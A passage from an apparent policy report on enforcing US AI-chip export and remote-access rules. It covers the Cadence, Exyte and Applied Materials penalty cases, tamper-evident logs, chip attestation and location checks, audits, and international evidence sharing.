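- The customer database gave CSCC's address as 54 Beiya Road, which does not exist. The university has a building at 54 Deya Road.
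- Cadence China invited CSCC staff to training courses abroad. It addressed the letters to them at the university and stated that the university would pay their expenses.
- A sales representative's 2017 expense report named CSCC as the customer but also named the university twice.
- In May 2020 engineers supervised an installation at the university's north gate. A technician described one site as a "military based campus".
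- A credit manager wrote in April 2020 that there was "literally nothing about them in English" and that Cadence had never seen CSCC's accounts. Cadence China exported another $15.6 million of products to CSCC after that.

Most of these facts could have an innocent explanation on their own. A private company might work with a university, for example, and many small companies have little public presence. The inference becomes much stronger when several independent facts support it.

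Suppose a supplier has 100 customers with unclear ownership, and 10 of them are fronts. One warning sign appears in 80 per cent of fronts and 10 per cent of genuine companies, so eight fronts and nine genuine companies have it. A customer with that sign has a 47 per cent chance of being a front. If a second, unrelated sign appears in 50 per cent of fronts and 5 per cent of genuine companies, a customer with both has about a 90 per cent chance. The EAR do not set a percentage for "high probability", and investigators rarely have figures like these. They also have to show that somebody at the supplier was aware of the signs.

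Awareness at Cadence extended well above the local sales team. In August 2016 the vice president for the Asia-Pacific region wrote to a senior colleague that CSCC designed chips for the TianHe supercomputer. The university had been listed because of TianHe, so anyone who had read the listing notice had good reason to ask who CSCC was. Cadence China sold CSCC more than $43 million of products after that message.

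BIS combined what salespeople, technicians and finance staff knew and treated it all as the company's knowledge. Cadence settled, so no judge ruled on this approach, and American courts have disagreed about whether employees' knowledge can be combined this way. The question mattered less here because some salespeople knew enough on their own. Some of them had hidden the facts from Cadence's compliance staff, but that did not protect the company.

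Cadence eventually admitted the conduct and pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy. The criminal charge required a knowing and wilful violation, so "reason to know" was not enough. The instructions about names and the edited e-mail were especially useful for proving this, since people who hide a customer's identity usually know the reason for hiding it. When BIS announced the civil settlement, it described the transfers as "knowingly" made, a word that under the EAR can also cover awareness that a circumstance is highly probable.

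BIS could have penalised the 56 exports without proving knowledge, because supplying a listed party without a licence is a strict-liability offence, as Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action* (2025) explains. The law firm calls Cadence the first significant corporate case to rely expressly on the full definition of knowledge, after a $5.8 million settlement in August 2024. Members of Congress had criticised BIS for not using that definition. Relying on it matters more under the remote access rule, where there may be no violation without knowledge.

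Prosecutors started from the maximum criminal fine, twice the $45.3 million gain, and took off 20 per cent for cooperation and remedial work. That left a fine of $72.5 million, and Cadence also forfeited the $45.3 million. Cadence paid about $140.6 million in total, including BIS's civil penalty and after credits between the two agencies, or 3.1 times the value of the transactions. It also received three years' probation and had to carry out two internal audits.

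Cadence did not get full credit for cooperation, partly because it had not done enough to arrange interviews with certain employees in China. The records it gave the government came from outside China. An investigator may therefore be able to use copies of a Chinese subsidiary's e-mails held elsewhere to prove what the subsidiary knew.

### Applying the test to a data-centre operator

In the invented chain from Hangzhou to Johor, Meru Cloud rents 1,000 H100 chips to Tanglin Data, whose hidden parent is Northlake, a Chinese AI company. To show a breach of the remote access rule, BIS would need evidence that Meru knew both how much computing power it was supplying and that a D:5 company was getting it. Meru's reservation system would settle the first point, so the dispute would be over whether Meru knew that Northlake was getting the computing power.

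| Fact that should put Meru on notice | Where the evidence would be | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Users register with Northlake e-mail addresses | Meru's user accounts and support requests | Northlake is a contractor |
| Most administrators sign in from Hangzhou | Meru's access logs | Tanglin employs people there |
| A Northlake company pays or guarantees the bills | Meru's bank and credit records | Northlake is only a lender |
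| Tanglin has five employees and no product | Meru's customer file | Tanglin is a start-up |
| Meru's staff call the customer "Northlake" | Meru's e-mails and chats | Few are plausible |
| Northlake's engineers visit the servers | The Johor operator's visitor records | They are advising Tanglin |
| Northlake owns Tanglin's holding company | Records in the British Virgin Islands | None |

The rule also covers indirect access, so if Northlake gets more than the threshold, it would not help Meru to say that Northlake is merely one of Tanglin's customers.

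A signed promise from Tanglin would also give Meru little protection. Cadence obtained a letter of assurance from CSCC in January 2019. Hughes Hubbard & Reed conclude that a customer's own certificate does not outweigh warning signs unless the supplier also makes proper checks. Meru would do better to ask for audited accounts and proof of who funds Tanglin, and to stop the service if the answers do not make sense.

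When Meru learned each fact also matters. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule depends on what the party making the export or transfer knew at the time of the transaction. Suppose Meru starts renting the chips to Tanglin in March and sees the first sign of Northlake in June. BIS could not use the June discovery to prove that Meru knew in March. It is less clear whether Meru would need a licence simply to continue the rental, but BIS would have a much better case if Meru renewed or enlarged the contract in July. Investigators therefore need dated messages and old versions of the customer file, not just a current record that names Northlake.

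A criminal case about rentals before November 2026 would be particularly difficult, because an operator that relied on BIS's old cloud opinions could plausibly deny knowing it was breaking the law.

### Whether ignorance is an advantage

Critics often object that knowledge standards reward companies for not asking questions. If Meru never asks who owns Tanglin, BIS won't find the answer in Meru's file.

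The EAR deal with part of this problem by treating wilful avoidance as evidence of knowledge. An operator that skips the ownership checks in the remote access rule can hardly use its ignorance as a defence. A supplier that serves a large customer for months will also usually learn something about it. Cadence's staff created the training letters, expense claims and installation records without having to investigate CSCC.

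But ordinary carelessness does not count as knowledge, so BIS would have to prove that the supplier deliberately avoided learning the facts. An operator that lets its customers manage their own users and deletes sign-in records after 30 days may be avoiding evidence, protecting customers' privacy or saving money on storage. A company that carefully plans to avoid the facts will leave few messages about the plan.

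An internal investigation can also create liability. Cadence learned of the earlier violations through its 2020 review, so the later transfer to Phytium broke General Prohibition Ten. Still, only two of the 61 charges concerned Phytium, compared with 56 for supplying CSCC, and Cadence could have avoided the Phytium charges by ending the business completely. A company that investigates and then stops the business is in a much better position than one that never investigates.

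Requiring operators to collect and keep specified ownership and access records would remove most of the remaining advantage of ignorance. BIS could then penalise an operator for a missing record without proving why it was missing. The Remote Access Security Act instead covers negligent access, so BIS could penalise carelessness once it had written the necessary rules.

### Causing another company's violation

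A company can also be liable for a transfer that someone else carries out. Exyte's Chinese affiliate arranged for a local distributor to deliver 884 flowmeters, pressure transmitters and other parts to SMIC's Beijing subsidiary in 2021 and 2022. The goods were EAR99 items already in China, and they needed a licence only because the recipient was on the Entity List.

BIS charged Exyte with "causing" 13 violations by the local suppliers, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty on German Company* (2026). BIS did not have to show that Exyte had owned, exported or delivered the goods. Exyte had arranged the deliveries, which presumably would not have happened otherwise. The $1.5 million penalty was about 26 per cent of the legal maximum, and Arnold & Porter attribute the reduction to Exyte's voluntary disclosure.

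BIS could use the same theory against companies connected to a data centre. If a broker knows that Northlake needs a large cluster and arranges for Meru to provide it through Tanglin, the broker may have caused a violation without handling a chip or running a server. The broker's messages and commission payments would be the evidence.

The argument is harder if the broker deceived Meru. A supplier can violate the Entity List restrictions without knowing who the recipient is, so Exyte's suppliers did not need to understand the deal to commit a violation. But an innocent Meru may not have violated the remote access rule, in which case there was no violation for the broker to cause. BIS could argue that the broker's own knowledge is enough, but the safer charge would probably be making false statements to hide the customer's identity. To support that charge, investigators would need to preserve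 the ownership form and any later answers that the broker or Tanglin gave Meru.

### Choosing a response when the evidence is incomplete

The government does not have to wait for proof of a crime. This table puts its main options roughly in order of the proof they need:

| Response | What the government needs | Cost if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Licence conditions or refusal | A risk that the licensing policy lets it act on; no past violation | A lost, delayed or more expensive sale |
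| Letter requiring a licence | For military users, an "unacceptable risk" of a prohibited use or diversion | Lawful business stops while BIS considers applications |
| Entity List designation | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that a party threatens US security or foreign policy interests | A foreign company loses American supplies, perhaps for years |
| Temporary denial order | Evidence that an order is necessary to prevent an imminent violation | A company loses its export privileges, often before it can respond |
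| Civil penalty | Proof that a violation is more likely than not; knowledge for some charges | An innocent company pays a large fine |
| Criminal conviction | Proof beyond reasonable doubt, including wilfulness | An innocent person may go to prison |

BIS used several of these against CSCC and Cadence. It subpoenaed Cadence in February 2021. In November it sent the company a letter requiring a licence, because there was an unacceptable risk that CSCC was acting as a front for the university. It added CSCC to the Entity List as an alias of the university in June 2022. The penalties followed in July 2025, more than four years after the subpoena.

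The faster measures protected against future sales to CSCC but did not punish Cadence for past ones. They can still make a later penalty case easier to prove, because a supplier that has received a letter about a customer can no longer plausibly claim ignorance of the risk. Warning letters, which carry no fine, can have a similar effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security sent 455 of them in fiscal 2025, compared with ten civil fines.

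A letter can still do a lot of damage if it is too broad. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic led the company to disable two models for everyone. A letter that named a suspicious customer or a particular data centre would do much less harm if the suspicion proved wrong.

Losing access to new chips may threaten a foreign cloud company with few assets in the United States more than a fine that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cannot collect. In its explanation of the remote access rule, BIS mentions Entity List designations and temporary export prohibitions for foreign parties involved in evasion. But adding Meru to the Entity List because of Tanglin would also make it harder for Meru's lawful customers to get new capacity. If BIS had only a few foreign sign-ins and an unclear ownership chart as evidence, it could instead make Meru's next chip licence conditional on reporting who uses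 the machines. Listing would be easier to justify if Meru's own staff were calling the customer Northlake.

### Maximum penalties and time limits

Under the Export Control Reform Act, a person who wilfully violates the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. The maximum civil penalty is about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, and BIS can take away export privileges. Cadence instead pleaded guilty under the general conspiracy law, which lets a court fine a company up to $500,000 or twice the gain from the offence, whichever is higher.

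The value of a transaction under the remote access rule is not obvious. Suppose Meru's 1,000 chips cost $30,000 each and it rents each one out for $2.50 an hour. Renting them all for 90 days brings in $5.4 million, but the chips are worth $30 million. The maximum civil penalty would be $10.8 million based on the rental value and $60 million based on the chip value. BIS can argue for the higher figure because the rule controls the transfer of the chips, but no sale has taken place if Meru already owns them and only their use changes.

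The general federal time limit for civil penalties and most crimes is five years, and the Export Control Reform Act does not set a longer one. In April 2024 Congress extended the limit to ten years for violations of the emergency-powers law behind most American sanctions. If conduct broke both sets of rules, the government may therefore still be able to bring a sanctions case after the time limit for an export charge has passed. A conspiracy charge can also cover older conduct, because the five years normally run from the last act that furthered the conspiracy.

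These limits could have blocked the civil case against Cadence. The last of the 34 sales to CSCC that BIS charged was on 29 June 2020, more than five years before the settlement. Cadence had signed agreements that paused the time limits, which the Department of Justice credited as cooperation. If a company refused to sign such agreements, BIS would have to bring charges while it was still collecting evidence, or lose the chance to charge the older violations.

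### Applied Materials and the price of a violation

Applied Materials paid the maximum civil penalty for sending or trying to send 56 shipments of chip-making equipment from South Korea to SMIC without licences between November 2020 and July 2022. According to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026), the company partly built the machines in the United States, finished them in Korea and argued that the Korean work made them foreign products. BIS rejected this and cited evidence of active evasion after a 2020 letter that required a licence.

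The shipments were worth about $126 million and the penalty was $252.5 million. BIS also suspended a three-year ban on exporting, which it can activate if the company breaks the settlement. The Justice Department closed its investigation without action. The size of a penalty is therefore a poor guide to whether prosecutors could prove a crime:

| Case | Value of transactions | Total penalty | Penalty divided by value |
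|---|---|---|---|
| Exyte | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 0.5 |
| Applied Materials | About $126 million | $252.5 million | 2.0 |
| Cadence | $45.3 million | $140.6 million | 3.1 |

Cadence's ratio is the highest because it paid a criminal fine and a forfeiture as well as a civil penalty.

A penalty of twice the contract value sounds severe, but whether it deters depends on the chance of having to pay it. Suppose a supplier can earn a $20 million profit on an illegal $100 million contract and expects a $200 million penalty if BIS proves the case. If the chance of a penalty is *p*, the contract is worth this much on average:

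$20 million − *p* × $200 million

The result is negative only if *p* is above 10 per cent. If the supplier expects to halve the penalty by settling, *p* has to exceed 20 per cent. At Exyte's ratio it would have to exceed 38 per cent, and at Cadence's about 6 per cent. Nobody knows the real value of *p*, because nobody knows how many violations go undetected.

Delay weakens the threat of a penalty further. Exyte and Applied Materials settled about five years after their first violations, and Cadence after nearly ten. For a supplier that discounts future costs by 8 per cent a year, a $200 million penalty in five years is equivalent to about $136 million today. The chance of a penalty would then have to exceed about 15 per cent to deter the supplier. With a delay of 11 years, the median for the seven companies in the earlier table of software and data cases, it would have to exceed 23 per cent.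 Legal fees, loss of reputation and the risk of losing all export privileges strengthen the threat.

Lower penalties for voluntary disclosure can still improve deterrence if they lead companies to report enough violations that would otherwise stay hidden. If BIS punishes 8 per cent of violations at $200 million each, the average penalty across all violations is $16 million. If halving the penalty to $100 million raises the share punished to 25 per cent, the average rises to $25 million, which is more than the supplier's profit. A discount for a company that settles only after BIS has found the violation deters much less, although it can save years of litigation.

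The calculation also treats the company as a single decision-maker. The Cadence account executive who handled CSCC earned almost half of their 2020 pay from commissions potentially linked to that customer, while the company paid the penalty five years later. To deter someone in that position, an employer could hold back commissions until compliance staff have checked the customer, and prosecutors could charge individuals as well as the company.

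## Making cloud providers' records hard to falsify

Meru Cloud, the reseller in the invented chain from Hangzhou to Johor, would earn $5.4 million by renting 1,000 chips to Tanglin Data for 90 days. Meru also writes the log of who used the chips, which an investigator would rely on. If the log shows that the real customer was Northlake, a Chinese AI company, Meru could face a fine or lose its next shipment of chips, so it has good reasons to falsify the log.

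Meru could change an entry later, write a false one from the start, or leave one out. Making later changes detectable is fairly easy. Detecting false or missing entries is much harder and usually requires evidence from outside the company.

### Linking the entries of a log

In a hash-linked log, a program calculates a hash for each entry from the contents of that entry and the hash of the previous one. Real systems use formulas that produce very long values, but a toy formula is enough to show how the links work. Multiply the previous value by 7, add the number of chips in the new entry and keep the last three digits. Suppose Meru records the largest number of chips Tanglin used at once on each of four days, starting from a value of 0:

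| Date | Chips | Calculation | Value | Value if Meru changes 1,000 to 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 412 | 0 × 7 + 412 = 412 | 412 | 412 |
| 2 March | 1,000 | 412 × 7 + 1,000 = 3,884 | 884 | 584 |
| 3 March | 640 | 884 × 7 + 640 = 6,828 | 828 | 728 |
| 4 March | 603 | 828 × 7 + 603 = 6,399 | 399 | 699 |

Only the entry for 2 March is above the remote access rule's threshold of about 760 H100 chips, so Meru later changes it to 700. If Meru leaves the old value of 884 in place, anyone who repeats the calculation gets 584 and can see that the entry has changed. If Meru replaces 884 with 584, the value for 3 March no longer matches. To make the log consistent again, Meru has to recalculate every later value, which changes the last one to 699.

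Meru can do that in seconds if it holds the only copy, so it has to regularly send the latest value to someone outside the company, such as an auditor or BIS. If the auditor received 399 on the evening of 4 March, a log that ends in 699 cannot be the original. The auditor does not need to see the entries until there is a reason to check them.

The toy formula is too weak for real use because an entry of 1,700 chips would give the same hash as an entry of 700. With a standard formula such as SHA-256, no one knows a practical way to find two different entries with the same hash.

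If Meru deposits a value once a day, it can rewrite or delete that day's entries before the deposit, because no outside value covers them yet. Hourly deposits would leave less time for this. Meru could also be required to write an entry every hour, even when nothing happens, so that a gap would be obvious, although it could blame the gap on a fault.

The links cannot show that an entry was true or complete when Meru wrote it, however often Meru makes deposits. Every hash would still be correct if Meru entered 700 on 2 March instead of 1,000, or if it ran some of Tanglin's work on a second cluster and kept no log there.

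### Signed statements from chips

One way to reduce the reliance on Meru is to get part of the record from the chips. Remote attestation is a signed statement from a chip or server about its own identity and the software it is running. It typically works like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a unique secret key in each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, it calculates hashes of the software it loads.
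3. The auditor's computer sends the chip a new random number.
4. The chip signs the random number together with the software hashes.
5. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with a list of approved software.

The random number stops Meru from replaying an old answer. A valid reply shows that the chip's key was used after the auditor's request, and normally that the chip was running the listed software. If the approved software also counted the chip's working hours and signed the total, Meru could not change the total without invalidating the signature.

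Attestation would not identify Northlake, because chips don't record who owns the customer. It covers only the chips that the auditor knows about and can reach. It also depends on the manufacturer protecting its signing keys, the approved software having no serious flaws, and each secret key staying inside its chip.

That last condition may not hold. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that somebody with physical access to a chip could potentially extract its key, which another machine could then use to impersonate the chip. They propose identifying chips by hardware fingerprints instead. In small-scale tests, their prototype recognised chips it had seen before with up to 100 per cent accuracy. But in a fleet the size of Megaspeed's, with about 136,000 chips, an error rate of 0.1 per cent would misidentify about 136 of them.

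Signed usage records have had less testing. No known published trial has compared a commercial provider's signed totals with its customers' actual use, so the records' error rate is unknown.

### Checking where a chip is

Researchers have made more progress in verifying a chip's location. A "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a request, the chip signs its reply, and the server measures the delay. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre and has to cover the distance twice:

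maximum distance = 200 kilometres × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres away. It could be in Johor but not in Hangzhou, which is about 3,650 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 36 milliseconds. A reply after 60 milliseconds proves only that the chip is within 6,000 kilometres, so it could still be in Johor on a slow connection.

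Slow connections can therefore cause false alarms. *AI Compute Governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong about verifying AI chip location, measured delays from British Columbia to American cloud data centres in September 2024. For Microsoft's servers, the area of possible locations stretched across the Pacific. The post appears to treat round-trip times as one-way, which doubles the distances, but slow connections do enlarge the area.

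*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that a basic version of the check has worked on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia has since developed optional software that uses delays to estimate which country a chip is in. The Decoder, citing Reuters, describes the software as comparable in accuracy to other internet-based location services, but this comparison is not a measured error rate.

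*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested a way to check where rented chips are, using probes as reference points instead of trusting the region stated by the provider. Of the 169 probes that responded, one (0.6 per cent) reported a delay of less than a millisecond, which was impossible from its registered location. Its operator had probably registered the wrong place. A single error like this could rule out the chip's true location, so the method picks the location that fits the most probes and discards the outlier.

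Deliberate evasion is a bigger concern than honest errors. An operator can send traffic by a roundabout route, which makes the result inconclusive. Avellar and Grunewald also note that unusually fast private connections can make a chip appear to be somewhere else. This works only if the check assumes ordinary internet speeds, because no connection can carry data faster than light. An intruder who controls a landmark server can report false times.

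Two papers propose partial remedies. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that better physical protection of the chip's key would make location checks much more trustworthy. It also describes a chip that could confirm it was in a permitted area without revealing where. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests comparing the result of a location check with data from internet providers, but does not consider that data sufficient by itself.

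Location checks have a modest cost, which Avellar and Grunewald estimate at under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. Fewer than 500 servers could give good accuracy worldwide, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location check for exported advanced chips.

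Even a perfect location check would not reveal illegal remote access to Tanglin's chips, because they are supposed to be in Johor. The check would be more useful in a dispute like the one over whether Megaspeed's chips were still in its data centres. It could also give an auditor a minimum count of working chips in a building to compare with the provider's log.

### Comparing the log with outside records

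Suppose Nvidia's sales records show that Meru received 2,000 H100s, and location checks place all of them in Johor. Over 90 days, they could supply 4.32 million chip-hours. Meru's log contains 2.3 million chip-hours of rentals and 292,000 of repairs and idle time. It doesn't account for the remaining 1.728 million, which is equivalent to 800 chips running constantly for 90 days and exceeds the threshold.

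Meru might say that it had switched those chips off, and a separate electricity meter on those racks could test that claim. The discrepancy proves that the log is incomplete, but it does not identify the missing customer.

Sales records also have gaps. Avellar and Grunewald explain that a few large distributors supply many scattered small resellers, so the manufacturer may not know where a chip ended up. They rate checks of export documents as low in effectiveness and useful mainly against less sophisticated offenders.

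Tanglin's accounts should show the same payments as Meru's. A discrepancy gives the auditor a good lead, but a match is weak evidence because both companies may want to hide Northlake. Records kept by someone with nothing to gain from helping Meru are better evidence, such as a bank statement obtained directly from the bank.

Network traffic could expose work that Meru left out of its log. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world to hash everything that enters or leaves. An auditor could later demand the original data for a particular hash, and a secure facility would check that data while protecting its privacy. If Meru hid a training run, it would still have to move the finished model out of the building, and the devices would hash it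 as it left.

Somebody has to store the original data in case the auditor asks for it. A 10-gigabit connection running at full capacity carries about 9.7 petabytes in 90 days, nearly 10,000 times the size of the one-terabyte model described earlier. The design also fails if anyone can add a cable that has no device on it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests combining such taps with power meters or other sensors. The auditor would check that each declared job was genuine and that the jobs together accounted for all the computing power. These devices could work with existing chips and would not depend on the chips' own security features.

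All these comparisons can still miss a building the auditor does not know about. The International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities in its early years, and Avellar and Grunewald consider this one reason it failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency later began using a broader range of information about each country. For chips, an auditor can reduce this risk by starting from manufacturers' sales instead of the provider's own list of data centres.

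### What an auditor does

An auditor first agrees on the scope, including the period, the sites, the customers and the question the audit must answer. If the auditor checked only whether Meru had a written policy on customer checks, Meru could pass even if it had never applied the policy to Tanglin. An audit for the remote access rule should cover at least every large customer's ownership and reserved capacity. Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers report each customer's computing use twice a year, with supporting billing and usage records.

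The auditor usually cannot check every chip, and a random sample is likely to reveal missing chips only if a fairly large number are gone. Suppose Meru lists 1,000 chips but 50 are missing. Checking a random 60 from the list has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If only five are missing, the chance falls to 27 per cent.

A sample from Meru's list cannot include a chip that Meru left off it, so the auditor also has to choose machines in the building and look for them on the list. Likewise, tracing payments in the bank account back to the customer log can reveal a customer that Meru never recorded.

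Avellar and Grunewald recommend collecting the inventory, a map of the racks and the names of the company's representatives before a site visit. Inspectors then check a random sample of serial numbers, take photographs with the time and location attached, and report any discrepancies.

Video inspections are cheaper than in-person ones but easier to fake. An inspector can make prerecorded or AI-generated video harder to use by telling staff to walk to a particular rack or hold up a code. Alternatively, BIS could order the owner to send a randomly chosen chip to an American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. This should cause little disruption, because data centres already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45 per cent a year in one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips. BIS would need a register of chips and owners to choose from, and embassy staff who could recognise a fake chip.

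Inspectors can also be deceived in person. The March 2026 indictment in the Super Micro case alleges that the defendants filled a site with non-working replicas of servers that they had already shipped to China. The replicas had manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. If so, an inspector who compared the stickers with an inventory would have found a match. Starting up a sample of the machines and having each one sign a random number would have exposed the replicas, unless someone had extracted the real chips' keys.

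An auditor's independence depends partly on who chooses and pays them. If Meru does both, an auditor who reports too many problems may lose a client. BIS could instead assign auditors from an approved list, charge all operators a fee to pay for them, and rotate them every few years. BIS has no accreditation system for such auditors, according to Avellar and Grunewald. It could also send its own officers, which would avoid the conflict of interest, but it is already short of staff.

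The January 2026 rule on chips for China provides a small working example of independent testing. Before each shipment, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must certify the chips' technical capabilities. Baker McKenzie notes that the laboratory may choose which sample to test, so the exporter cannot submit only the chips that suit it. But the laboratory does not examine who will use the chips in China.

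An outside auditor can also certify a company whose systems are not secure. The Dutch company DigiNotar issued digital certificates that browsers used to confirm that a website was genuine. PricewaterhouseCoopers had audited DigiNotar and certified that it met a recognised standard. In 2011 an intruder broke in and created more than 500 false certificates, one of which was used to intercept the traffic of Gmail users in Iran.

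The security company Fox-IT found basic weaknesses at DigiNotar, including a weak administrator password and missing antivirus software. DigiNotar had also kept most of its logs on the servers that the intruder had taken over, and Fox-IT found signs of tampering, so the absence of suspicious entries proved nothing. Hashes of the logs stored outside the company could have exposed the tampering, but the auditor would have had to require them.

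### The validated end-user programme

BIS has already designed a programme that combines several of these safeguards. A "validated end user" is a foreign company that BIS has vetted in advance, so that suppliers can send it certain items without a licence for each shipment. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended this arrangement to data centres.

Four US government departments would review each applicant. They would consider its customers, compliance record, business relationships and plan for protecting technology, and whether it agreed to on-site checks by American officials, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). The host country's government would also have to discuss assurances with the Commerce and State Departments. Malaysia's government would therefore have been involved in a Johor data centre before the chips arrived, when its cooperation was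 easiest to obtain.

If the application succeeded, BIS would name the data centre and its location in the EAR, and the authorisation letter would list the permitted items and any conditions. Avellar and Grunewald note that approved data centres have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, which BIS does not generally require of other chip owners. An inspector would therefore have a list to check during a visit.

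In 2025 BIS divided the programme into "universal" and "national" authorisations. According to a notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, applicants for a national authorisation had to be data-centre operators that owned their advanced computing capacity. The invented chain does not fit this requirement neatly, because one company runs the building in Johor and another, Meru, supplies the chips. *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748—Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* also called for a credible plan or a proven record on physical, digital and staff security.

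The programme's main strength was that data centres had to accept inspections to get chips more easily. BIS could withdraw that advantage without first winning a court case. The programme's main weakness was that data centres still supplied the regular reports, so the reports' accuracy would depend on how often officials visited and what they checked the reports against.

The programme has probably ended. Its guidelines were still in the regulations in August 2026, but Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, reports that the November rule removed the data-centre framework. Gayed writes an investment newsletter, and elsewhere in the article mentions the removal of only the programme's limits on computing power. Morrison Foerster say that BIS removed "most of" the January 2025 rule. That rule had created the universal and national versions of the programme,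 but the original data-centre programme was older. An operator would need to check the current text of the EAR before relying on an authorisation.

### How many data centres to inspect

Suppose there are 200 data centres, 10 of them are breaking the rules, and inspectors choose 30 at random. The chance that all 10 violators escape a visit is:

170/200 × 169/199 × … × 161/191 ≈ 0.19

The inspectors therefore have about an 81 per cent chance of visiting at least one violator. But each violator has only a 15 per cent chance (30 in 200) of a visit. On average the inspectors visit 1.5 violators and miss 8.5.

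The agency could truthfully say that its inspections were likely to find at least one violation, even though each violator could reasonably expect to escape. In the earlier example of a penalty after five years, it would take a risk of at least roughly 15 per cent to deter the supplier. The real risk would be lower than 15 per cent unless every visit to a violator led to the full penalty.

Visits will not always reveal a violation. If inspectors recognise only half of the violations at the sites they visit, each violator's chance of being caught falls to 7.5 per cent, and the chance of finding at least one violator falls to about 55 per cent. Repeating the inspections every year with a new random selection of 30 raises a data centre's chance of at least one visit to about 56 per cent over five years, although some of the logs may have expired by then.

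Better targeting helps more. Suppose comparisons of sales, electricity and usage records flag 40 of the 200 data centres, including eight of the 10 violators. If inspectors visit 25 of the flagged data centres and five of the others, they will on average reach about five violators instead of 1.5:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 40 | 160 |
| Violators | 8 | 2 |
| Visits | 25 | 5 |
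| Chance of a visit for each | 62.5% | 3.1% |

The five visits to unflagged data centres are still useful. Without them, an operator that learned how to avoid a flag would face no risk of inspection, and the agency could not estimate how many violators its comparisons were missing.

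## Sharing evidence among allied supplier states

The data centres that the remote access rule covers are all outside the United States, so most of the evidence of a breach will be too. BIS can inspect a site in Johor only if Malaysia agrees, and Malaysia lacks information that American agencies and companies have. On 1 December 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked how Washington expected his country to enforce the rule "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". He has asked the United States for a list of the importers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

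### What one government needs from another

In the invented chain from Hangzhou to Johor, suppose Malaysian officials discover that Northlake secretly owns Tanglin, which rents its chips from Meru. A detailed summary from them might be enough for BIS to put Meru on the Entity List, because BIS needs only reasonable cause. To fine Meru, BIS would want the contract, the reservation records, proof of who owns Tanglin and dated messages that show what Meru's staff knew.

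Prosecutors would also need copies of the original files and a written certificate that they are genuine. American law allows foreign companies to provide this certificate too.

Governments also attach conditions to what they share. Intelligence agencies often pass on information only if it is not used in court. BIS can use such a tip to decide where to look, but it then has to prove the same facts from a source it can disclose.

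### Mutual legal assistance

The usual route in a criminal case is a request for mutual legal assistance. The US Justice Department sends it to the Malaysian attorney general's office, which checks it and obtains a Malaysian court order requiring Meru to produce the records. In 2013 President Obama's review panel on intelligence found that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. That figure is old and concerns requests in the opposite direction, so it is only a rough guide. If Tanglin's rental ended on 30 November 2026 and Meru kept its sign-in logs for 90 days, Meru would delete the last entry on 28 February, but the answer to a request sent in January might not arrive until November.

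The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime has a quicker procedure for preserving data. One member can ask another to preserve computer records for at least 60 days while the requesting member prepares a formal request. The United States and Brazil are both members.

A bigger obstacle than delay may be that Malaysia and Singapore generally use compulsory powers on behalf of another country only if the conduct would also be a crime at home. Renting chips to a Chinese company is not in itself a crime in either country. American prosecutors would probably do better to ask for help with a suspected fraud or false declaration, since lying about the end user can be an offence in all three countries.

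The United States has general legal assistance treaties with Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, but apparently not with Singapore or Indonesia, though both can still help under their own laws. These treaties cover criminal cases, while most BIS fines are civil. A U.S. court can suspend the deadline for bringing criminal charges for up to three years while prosecutors wait for foreign evidence, but the extra time does not help recover logs that have been deleted.

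### Direct requests and the CLOUD Act

The CLOUD Act of 2018 is a partial remedy. It confirms that a provider under American jurisdiction must hand over data it controls, wherever it stores them. If Tanglin rented its chips from an American company's data centre in Singapore, prosecutors could serve that company with a warrant in the United States. They could not serve one on Meru if it had no American business.

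The act also lets the United States make agreements under which each country's investigators can send orders directly to the other's providers. An agreement with Britain took effect in October 2022 and one with Australia in January 2024. The Justice Department told Congress that in roughly the first two years British authorities sent more than 20,000 orders to American providers, nearly all of them for wiretaps, while American authorities sent 63 to British ones. Investigators can evidently use the system on a large scale, but a chip case would require American orders to foreign providers, and American authorities have sent few of those.

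The agreements cover only serious crimes, which in the British case means those with a maximum sentence of at least three years. This includes wilful export violations but not civil cases. An American order to a British provider also may not target a company registered in Britain, so Northlake could avoid such orders by renting through a British subsidiary. The agreements remove legal barriers to answering an order, but they do not by themselves oblige a provider to answer. None of the five countries named in the remote access rule is known to have such an agreement.

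Bank records may be easier to get. In a criminal investigation, American authorities can subpoena a foreign bank that has an account with a bank in the United States, as many large Asian banks do. If Tanglin uses such a bank, the bank's records could show who funds Tanglin, and prosecutors could get them without asking Meru.

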